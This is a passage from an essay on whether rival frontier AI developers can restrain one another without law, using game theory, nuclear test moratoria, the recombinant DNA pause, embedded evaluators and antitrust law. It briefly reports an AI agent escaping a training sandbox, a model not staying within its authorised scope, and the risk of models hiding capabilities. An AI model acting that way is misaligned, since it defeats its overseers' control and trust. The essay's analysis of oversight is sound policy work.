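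AI developers can see when a rival releases a model, but not what it is training or which tests it has skipped. Diamond dealers were secretive too, but their system only needed them to reveal when a member had failed to pay. Developers could similarly disclose whether an outside test had taken place without revealing the model's design. However, an unpaid dealer knows immediately and complains, while a skipped safety test may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Developers therefore need inspectors more than diamond dealers did.

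Developers also have few sanctions between a public complaint and a complete break in relations. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha 2026) describes a provision that lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. That might deter a rival, but, like other retaliation in kind, it would leave the public worse off, because neither developer would then have full safeguards. Mengesha prefers financial bonds, which a company would forfeit if it failed to carry out a response it had promised.

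The power to exclude is weaker still, because no association of developers controls anything a rival needs. In the diamond trade, the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 percent of the world's rough stones when Bernstein wrote. It stopped inviting buyers who refused the box of stones it offered them and gave better stones to those who followed its rules. The chipmaker Nvidia is perhaps the nearest equivalent in AI, but it profits when its customers race one another, and Google designs its own chips. The US government can cut off foreign developers with export controls, which are law.

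Membership also changes quickly. The start-up Inflection was one of seven companies that gave the White House voluntary safety commitments in July 2023. Eight months later, Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. DeepSeek started in 2023 and was a serious competitor by early 2025. Anthropic, which began in 2021, is also a newcomer by the standard of Shasta County, where Ellis was still one after ten years.

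Frontier developers therefore satisfy the first condition in part and the other four poorly. They could improve information and sanctions on their own, but would find it much harder to exclude a determined rival or keep membership stable.

### The shadow of the law

Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser introduced the phrase "bargaining in the shadow of the law" in a 1979 article on divorce. Most divorcing couples settle without a trial, but both sides have some idea of what a judge would order if the talks failed, and this affects the terms they agree to.

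Ellickson thought that Shasta neighbours settled most disputes without being influenced by the law. Even the lawyers he interviewed often did not know which land was open range. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of his book, points out that he allows in places for "feedback loops" between law and informal order. AI companies employ many lawyers and are much less likely than ranchers to overlook the law.

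A promise can also gain legal weight without a new statute. If most developers test their models for a certain danger and one stops, anyone its model then injures can use the other companies' practice as evidence that the developer was careless. Courts may also expect more than an industry's usual practice. In *T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, though few tug owners supplied them. Regulators may also treat a broken public promise as deceiving consumers.

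Shareholders can also sue directors, but American courts usually leave business decisions to the board, so a short delay for safety would probably survive a challenge. Anthropic has extra protection as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit.

The threat of legal action can also discourage cooperation. After a 1951 antitrust suit over its refusal to deal with Germans, the diamond club adopted a rule warning members against restraint of trade. Antitrust law gives AI developers a similar reason to be careful about agreeing to slow down.

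### Companies are easier to replace than states

Unlike a country, an AI company can be sold to a rival or an investor, and the new owner may not share the old one's views on safety. Some of the Philippine societies had a similar problem when members sold or divided their shares. They began to require approval before a sale, and a few made newcomers sign an agreement accepting the rules. A developer could put a similar condition in its charter or in a contract, but it would then be relying on law.

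Promises would be even harder to uphold in bankruptcy. The diamond club would consider readmitting bankrupt members only after they had arranged to repay their debts in full. An American bankruptcy court focuses more on what creditors can recover, and might let a failed developer sell its model weights to a buyer who had made no such promises.

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) argues that AI is shifting power from governments to companies. He compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which in his account controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. The comparison also shows the limits of corporate power, because even a company with an army was subject to statute. Parliament began regulating the company in 1773, later removed its trading monopolies, and in 1858, 85 years after it began, transferred the company's rule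 over India to the Crown.

### American and Chinese developers

Dealings between American and Chinese developers most resemble those between states, because no common authority can compel both. An American court can order a company in Hangzhou to pay damages, but the order may be hard to enforce unless the company has assets outside China. Chinese courts have much the same difficulty with a company in San Francisco.

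The diamond trade shows that private enforcement can work across borders. Each exchange in the trade's international federation agreed to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allowed, and a dealer who defaulted could lose access to all of them. This worked because dealers wanted to trade abroad. American and Chinese AI developers have much less business with one another to lose. The most effective threat is to withhold the American chips that Chinese companies need, but the US government controls that decision, not the developers.

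Governments also decide how far their companies may cooperate. A Chinese developer is unlikely to let American inspectors into its data centres without Beijing's permission, even if its executives have promised access. Private understandings between the two countries' developers therefore depend partly on relations between their governments, and Bull's theory applies directly to those relations.

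### What survives of each theory

Bull's claim that rules can work without being law also holds for companies, and the ranchers Ellickson studied are better evidence for it than the ancient Greeks. The balance of power between American and Chinese developers matters as much as Bull thought, but the balance among American developers matters much less.

Hobbes was too pessimistic about people who need one another's future cooperation. His argument still applies to Frank Ellis and to any developer that expects to win outright. The claim that law creates the parties is also stronger for companies than for dealers or ranchers, who would exist without law.

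Hart's theory probably fits these cases best. The ranchers had few secondary rules of their own, but they had the close ties and stable surroundings that he thought a group without such rules would need. The diamond dealers and Philippine irrigators had officials and procedures to apply their rules and punish breaches, most of which they had set up themselves. Frontier developers are too secretive, and their field changes too quickly, for them to keep order as the ranchers did. They would need something more like the diamond club, with a way to deter members from leaving.

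## Whether rivals can restrain one another without enforcement

A company considering delaying a training run has to guess what its rivals will do with the extra time. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose, can show when two rivals will hold back even though nobody would punish them for racing. Whether they hold back depends in large part on how soon each finds out what the other is doing.

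### Two developers and one choice

Suppose two developers, A and B, decide every few months whether to hold back or race. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's. The payoffs reflect everything each company cares about, including profit and the chance of a disaster.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A in both cases. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back fail in this game even if both parties act at the same moment, whereas Hobbes worried about the party that has to perform first.

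Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield analysed AI safety in this way in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They named five things that would make companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust, and the other four are changes to the numbers in the table: a better result when both hold back, a smaller loss for a company that holds back alone, a smaller gain for one that races alone, and a worse result when both race.

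Developers face this choice again and again, which gives them a way to punish each other. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races in every later period. Let d be the weight a company puts on the next period compared with this one, so that a payoff of 3 next period is worth 3d today, and a payoff of 3 in the period after that is worth 3d². A company that always holds back gets 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A company that cheats gets 5 once and 1 from then on, which adds up to 5 + d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if

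3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. Two companies that give the next period at least half the weight of the present one can restrain each other without outside help. They may still fail, because racing every time is also stable if each expects the other to race.

Racing for ever is a drastic response, especially to a breach that may have been a misunderstanding. A company could instead race for one period and then forgive, if the offender holds back during that period. The offender then gets 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3. Restraint now requires 3 + 3d to be at least 5, so d has to be at least 0.67, which means that forgiveness works only between more patient companies.

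### Cheating that nobody sees

So far B has learned of A's breach by the next period. But a training run takes place inside a company's own data centres, and a rival may not notice it for a long time. If A collects 5 for L periods before B responds, and 1 from then on, cheating is worth

5(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + d^L/(1 − d).

Holding back is at least as good as this if d to the power L is at least 0.5. When B responds after one period, d must be at least 0.5, as before. The minimum rises to 0.71 when B takes two periods and to 0.84 when it takes four. Secrecy therefore makes restraint harder even if the companies are no less patient.

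The weight d also depends on how likely the race is to continue into the next period. It could end with an outright win by one developer, a government takeover of the projects, or a disaster. Suppose a patient company values the next period at 0.95 of this one but sees a 30 percent chance in each period that the race will end. Its d is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is enough to sustain restraint if rivals catch cheating after one period, but too little if they need two.

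If companies decide monthly and the race has a 10 percent chance of ending each month, d is 0.9 for a company with no other reason to be impatient. Restraint can then survive cheating that stays hidden for six months, because 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, but not for seven, because 0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48.

These calculations probably make restraint look easier to sustain than it is, because they give a company that races alone a payoff of 5 however the race turns out. If racing alone might bring a permanent lead, that payoff should be larger. If the payoff is T and racing is detected promptly, restraint requires d to be at least (T − 3)/(T − 1), so a T of 21 requires a d of at least 0.9. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors. A developer that agrees with him, and expects to reach that point before its rivals, has both a larger T and a smaller d.

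### When each would rather hold back

The 5 might fall to 2 if both developers came to think that racing alone is so dangerous that even the winner would gain little. Each would then prefer to hold back, as long as the other did too. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a similar problem in 1755, in which hunters can catch a deer only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them may run off after a hare.

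If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing if p is at least 0.5. In this assurance problem, two developers who both want restraint can both race because each puts the other's chance of holding back at 40 percent.

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 why talking to each other may not be enough for rivals to restrain one another. In this version of the game, a company that intends to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races too. It therefore wants its rival to hold back, and it would make the same reassuring announcement as a company that sincerely planned to hold back.

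Which game the developers are playing depends on what they believe. Altman and Brockman complained, as a company in an assurance problem would, that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors keep comparable standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also quotes their statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If they mean it, racing alone should not tempt them much. Mark Zuckerberg, who plays down the danger of runaway AI, may see more to gain from racing alone. One such rival is enough to make a cautious company think it unlikely that its competitors will hold back.

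### What a fine would change

Suppose a legislature fines any developer that races in the original game, where the temptation is 5. Let q be the probability that officials catch a breach and F the fine. If the other developer holds back, racing is worth 5 − qF on average and holding back is worth 3, so the expected fine, qF, must be at least 2 to deter racing. An expected fine that large also makes holding back the better choice when the other developer races.

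A fine of 2 is enough to deter breaches only if officials catch every one. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be 20, and a company that cannot pay 20 has little reason to fear the amount beyond its means. A statute with a heavy penalty and no inspectors may therefore deter very little. Laws require verification just as pledges do, though a statute can give inspectors the right to enter a building over its owner's objection.

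A weak law can still help. An expected fine of 1 for each period of racing would not stop a company that thinks only of the present. In repeated play, it lowers the minimum d needed for restraint from 0.5 to 0.25, because the fine reduces the gain from racing both during the breach and after it. In the assurance version, an expected fine of 0.5 lowers the confidence a company needs in the other from 50 to 25 percent. So rivals who nearly trust each other may need only a light penalty, as long as somebody is likely to impose it.

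### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, just after it had finished a long series of tests. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they had already planned. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open, if the Soviets stopped too. The Soviets had resumed testing by that date and exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, but Eisenhower kept to the pause anyway. For almost three years after that, none of the three countries held a nuclear test, although they had no treaty or inspectors.

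Each side could detect most breaches of the nuclear test moratorium from a distance. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, and seismographs pick up large explosions underground. Small underground tests were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and the talks stalled over how many inspections each side would allow on its soil. The parties also had no one to decide what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which their government decided did not count as tests.

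The understanding weakened at the end of 1959, when Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The understanding collapsed on 30 August 1961, when the Soviet government announced during the Berlin crisis that it would test again. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest man-made explosion ever.

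A programme of that size takes months to prepare, and the Soviets had prepared it in secret while the talks went on. The Americans resumed testing underground within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. They knew of the breach at once, but L in the game was several months because they needed that long to respond fully. Similarly, an AI developer that learned in March that a rival had begun a large training run in January might still need until summer to secure the chips and data for its own.

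President Kennedy said in 1962 that the United States would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". The treaty he and the Soviets concluded in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could already detect the other's tests for itself. It did not ban underground tests, because the two sides still could not agree on how to check them.

Unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, a training run produces no fallout that rivals could detect. Rivals can estimate a data centre's power supply from satellite photographs, but they can't tell from the photographs whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

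### The nuclear cuts of 1991

After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials feared that the Soviet government might lose control of the thousands of short-range nuclear weapons it kept across its republics. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviets to do likewise but did not wait for them to agree. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

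The two governments had spent nine years, with interruptions, negotiating the treaty on long-range weapons they signed that July. They announced the short-range cuts, which covered several thousand warheads, in little more than a week. By mid-1992 the Americans had brought their weapons home and the Russians had collected theirs from the other republics.

Neither side could inspect the other's cuts, and this mattered more as relations got worse. American officials have since accused Russia of failing to fully carry out what Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised. Without agreed records or inspections, outsiders have no good way to settle the dispute.

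Bush took little risk in 1991 because the weapons he cut had lost most of their use. Nuclear artillery in West Germany was there to stop a Soviet invasion, and Germany had reunified the year before. The temptation was therefore nowhere near 5, and Bush would probably have been content with many of the cuts even if Gorbachev had done nothing. AI developers may be able to exchange similar steps that each already half wants to take, such as better protection against theft. The 1991 cuts are much weaker evidence that a company would give up the training run it expected to win with.

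### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, but they still ruled out the most dangerous ones.

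Scientists appear to have kept the pause, although no law required it and they competed fiercely to publish first. It covered only part of their work, so they had plenty of other experiments to do. They also knew that scientists would soon meet to reconsider it. Many who signed the letter could have done the paused experiments themselves, and Berg had already postponed one of his own.

Biologists would also have gained almost nothing by breaking the pause in secret, because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a secret training run without describing it to anyone. The biologists also depended on public money. Berg's letter asked the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of such research, to consider drawing up guidelines, so a laboratory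 that ignored the pause could reasonably fear for its next grant. Commercial pressure was still slight, since Genentech, the first company to build a business on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976.

A similar appeal failed in AI. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures but no laboratory paused. He thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow. That may be part of it, but Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense at the time, and companies that see no use in a pause will not take one even if they trust each other to follow.

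### Anthropic's changing promise

Anthropic made the best-known promise to hold back regardless of what other developers did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company not to release a model it found too risky until it had adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had revised parts of its safety policy well before 2026. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts one change. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time it had a model that needed the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, it had published capability thresholds for the fourth, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The missing tests may not have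 mattered much for safety, but the company had been free to rewrite a promise shortly before it came due, and most outsiders learned of the change only when a journalist compared the documents.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further and dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a June essay that Felstead quotes, the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

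The change makes some strategic sense. In the repeated game, a company that holds back no matter what its rival does gives that rival a reason to race and collect the payoff of 5 every time. Restraint lasts only if each side would stop holding back when the other races. Anthropic gave a similar reason in June, when it said that pausing alone would change who led without creating the wider deliberation the world lacked. It also feared that the least careful developers might catch up.

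If every company promises to slow down once the others do, they can all keep their promises without slowing down. One company has to slow down first, or an outsider has to confirm that they are all slowing down together. Anthropic's conditions were also hard to meet. According to Felstead, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. No body existed to do any of this, and "we expect" is a weaker commitment than "we will". A rival that had watched Anthropic drop its earlier pledge had some reason to discount the new one.

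OpenAI's leaders took a similar position in September. Jakub Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (*OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, The Straits Times). Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reads him as saying that OpenAI would hold back from further scaling on its own when it had to, but could not solve the problem alone. *Gambling with our lives* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Altman told a company meeting that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps along with several other developers, but that others might refuse. A few days later he wrote that no competitive pressure among American companies should justify recklessness, and that companies should do what they could themselves before turning to governments (*Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança*, Exame, 2026).

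### The pauses of 2026

The two companies held back several times during the year. The table draws on the developers' announcements and on reports by Constantin, Tech Trenches and Reuters.

| When | Developer | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | Advanced cyber abilities |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face and the abilities of the coming Astra model |
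| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had escaped from a training sandbox, a supposedly sealed computing environment |
| October | OpenAI | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment |
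| November onwards | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse |

These pauses hurt the developers that made them. Altman and Brockman described OpenAI's September pause as a competitive loss. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. In November he called later launch setbacks "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The developers' record of restraint is therefore better than Hobbes would have predicted.

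But neither company made any pause in the table conditional on what its rivals did, or mentioned a rival's pause when explaining its own. The six cases show that the leading companies will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but not that one company's restraint can lead another to hold back.

Some of the caution also protected the companies themselves. If thieves could copy a new model soon after Anthropic had trained it, the company would have paid to train a model for its competitors. Waiting for better security could then be worth more than racing, even if everyone else raced. OpenAI had good reason to stop after its agents had escaped, since another attack would have brought lawsuits and more attention from Congress. A company needs an agreement only for a delay that mainly benefits other people.

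### Six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic's delay of its next training run is the closest of these cases to pacing because, as Amodei said explicitly, no incident prompted it. He described the delay as a way to hold the company to a higher standard. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, with more than 100 to follow, and built highly restricted computing clusters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and put off full internal use of one frontier model. Anthropic promised to extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January.

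This was at least an answer to Amodei's question about earlier proposals, which was what a company would do with the extra time. Outsiders still cannot tell how much safer the next model will be. The figure of 18,000 problems means little unless one knows how many were serious.

The 14-day rule, which keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for its first two weeks, requires a smaller sacrifice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If Anthropic gave up all such help for 14 days, it would lose about seven days' progress. But it gives up only its newest model and can still use older ones, so it probably loses less than a week for each frontier model. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require could set Anthropic back up to six weeks by the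 same calculation.

A company loses little by following this rule, so it is sensible to try it alone. Amodei says that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that the company may lengthen the wait. A rival that wanted to reciprocate could also copy the rule without losing much, since it would lose less than two weeks a year if it released two flagship models.

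### What rivals did meanwhile

Competitors did not visibly slow down in response to any of this. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the month OpenAI paused. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading.

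Launches are a poor measure of reciprocity, though. A company usually finishes training a model weeks or months before launching it, so Google's November models are weak evidence of what it decided after hearing of Anthropic's delay. The delay was also hard to notice before Amodei publicised it on 30 November, because Anthropic had disclosed it among the risk factors in its prospectus. A rival that wanted to match the six-week delay would have had little time to say so by early December.

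Bush's announcement in 1991 worked partly because he named specific weapons and publicly invited Gorbachev to cut the same ones. Anthropic made no such request of its rivals. Amodei offered the company's measures as useful examples and directed his main request to Congress. A developer that wanted a reciprocal step could announce a six-week delay and offer to add another six weeks if two named competitors joined it. The first six weeks would be a unilateral precaution, and the competitors' response would show whether they were willing to reciprocate. Lawyers might object, since competition law may treat an agreement to delay products as a cartel.

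Some influence may work more slowly. Amodei believes that good practices spread because recruits and customers ask for them. In September, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer matching another's safety commitment within days. Admitting evaluators means giving up some privacy, but not a training run.

### Six people inside Anthropic

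In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. In the game, they are meant to shorten L, the time a company can cheat before its rivals respond. They can also raise p, each company's confidence in the other.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work from outside before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of the company's February 2026 risk report. The reviewers saw the draft of an internal review and five passages that the public version leaves out, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. They had much more information than the public, but they still relied on what Anthropic chose to write down for them.

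In October, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

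METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can demand redactions only within narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted. These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

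Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

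Thezvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because even companies acting in good faith have intellectual property to hide. The exclusion of model architecture supports his claim. But many employees at a secretive company don't see its most valuable designs either, so whether the access is employee-like depends on which employees it is compared with. It matters more whether evaluators can see what they need to check a particular promise.

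To confirm that Anthropic did not begin pretraining before January, METR would need to know what the company's large clusters were doing, but not how the model works. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts safety research, and the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. An evaluator would have to review many projects and argue about some of them. A pledge to stay below a certain capability level would be harder still to check, because the evaluator would have to judge whether the model was hiding what it could do. Anthropic lists the ability to notice this among the qualifications of a good evaluator.

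Six people may be too few for this. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, and that problems tend to be in whatever nobody had time to review. His company sells security services, but the small size of the team supports his point. METR may eventually be able to send more people, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

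METR has also had security problems. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An evaluator embedded at several developers would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted their secrets. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit access, though they can also use security as an excuse.

### Bank examiners without a banking law

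Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or lawfully refuse to show them its books, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no statute requires it to keep METR's team if the findings become embarrassing. Bank examiners normally keep their reports confidential, though, while METR can publish. If Anthropic shut the team out, METR could at least say so, and rivals and customers would draw their own conclusions.

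METR's published finding on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is an encouraging early result. It concerns what Amodei says alarms him, and competitors would be glad to know it. A company that wanted only flattering reviews would probably have tried to keep it private. But Anthropic had already said much the same in public, so the finding does not show what would happen if METR caught the company breaking a promise.

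Reciprocal restraint requires OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each to have information they trust about what the others are doing, so one developer's openness is not enough. A single trusted evaluator inside all three could provide this without passing any company's secrets to the others, by reporting only whether each was keeping to the agreed delay. Felstead describes a scheme of this kind by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, the others are told and pause work on similar models, and all resume once the developer has dealt with the danger. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

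Such an auditor could reduce L from many months to a few weeks among the companies that give it access. At a monthly d of 0.9, that would leave a comfortable margin for restraint. But the auditor would tell them nothing about a developer that refused access, whether by choice or on its government's orders.

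## Whether competition law lets developers agree to slow down

Three companies could agree to let a common auditor tell them when to stop training, but their lawyers might advise against it. In the United States, competitors who agree to produce less may have to pay their customers three times the losses the agreement caused, and the executives responsible can go to prison. Developers may therefore need a law that permits them to coordinate, even if they don't need one that requires it.

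Under this permission argument, unlike Hobbes's, rivals might keep their promises without a power to enforce them, but an existing law prevents them from agreeing. The argument does not support the general claim that order requires law, because companies under no competition law would need no permission. Bull, who noticed that law can obstruct order, could have accepted this argument. For American companies in 2026, though, the practical result may be much the same, with no joint slowdown until the government acts.

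### Agreements in restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, it would outlaw many ordinary business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which first requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or making products worse. The companies can then argue that it helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefits.

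Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, called illegal per se, without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, which the Supreme Court considers so likely to harm competition that a full inquiry would waste time.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate it. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 were therefore lawful under section 1 if each company decided alone. A careful lawyer would have told them not to link a pause to anything a rival did, so their record is weaker evidence of developers being unwilling to reciprocate than it first appears.

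A joint slowdown resembles an agreement to limit output. If three cement makers each agree to shut a kiln for six months, cement becomes scarcer and customers pay more. Developers who agree to stop training would likewise release fewer new models, and later. The comparison is imperfect, because the developers would keep selling their existing models. But American officials have treated agreements to slow innovation as restraints of trade. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the courts never ruled on whether the alleged agreement was illegal.

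Safety is a risky defence for an agreement to slow down. Felstead discusses a 1978 case in which a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and a trade could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous. Amodei's case for pacing is uncomfortably similar, but Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale.

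### Three agreements

It would almost certainly be legal for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to share their methods for testing whether a model can break into computers. Each company would still decide what to build and when to release it, and better tests could improve all their products. A court would apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, and would probably find little harm. OpenAI and Anthropic went somewhat further in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Tests on unreleased models would show each company roughly what its rivals were about to launch, and companies that know each other's plans find it easier to stop competing.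 An outside laboratory could reduce this risk by running the tests and reporting only whether a model passed.

The legality of a common safety threshold for release is less certain. Suppose the three companies agree not to release any model that can break into a typical company network until it has passed certain checks. Many industries have product standards, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason because they can help buyers. The threshold would be easier to defend if it addressed a specific danger, outside experts helped write it, and any developer could take the test.

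A shared safety threshold would be harder to defend if it kept out a cheaper rival without good reason. In *Allied Tube* (1988), a maker of steel conduit for electrical wiring had helped pack a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the association's model code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying. Makers of open-weight models might bring a similar complaint against a threshold that required every developer to keep its weights secret.

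Publishing a standard is also legally safer than promising to obey it, because if each company decides for itself whether to follow the standard, customers can still buy from one that doesn't. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, notes that Amodei's plan could extend to limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Such limits look more like restrictions on output than like a product standard. A court would probably uphold a narrow threshold for release, but it would be much more likely to strike down a joint cap on computing power.

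A joint six-month pause would be the hardest of the three to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a considerable risk that a formal pausing agreement would be condemned outright. Separate contracts with a common auditor would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason, because an independent tester applying fixed criteria would trigger the pause. Even then, one company's failed test would stop another company's work. A pause that began on 1 March regardless of test results would lack that argument. Courts sometimes decline to condemn an agreement outright when they have little experience with its kind, but the companies would still have to overcome the engineers' case.

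Felstead also notes that the features that make a pause effective make it riskier in court. Rivals can trust a pause more if they have made firm commitments and must report to one another, submit to checks and face penalties for breaches, but these terms are also evidence of an agreement. Developers could deny a vague understanding more easily, but they could also break it much more easily.

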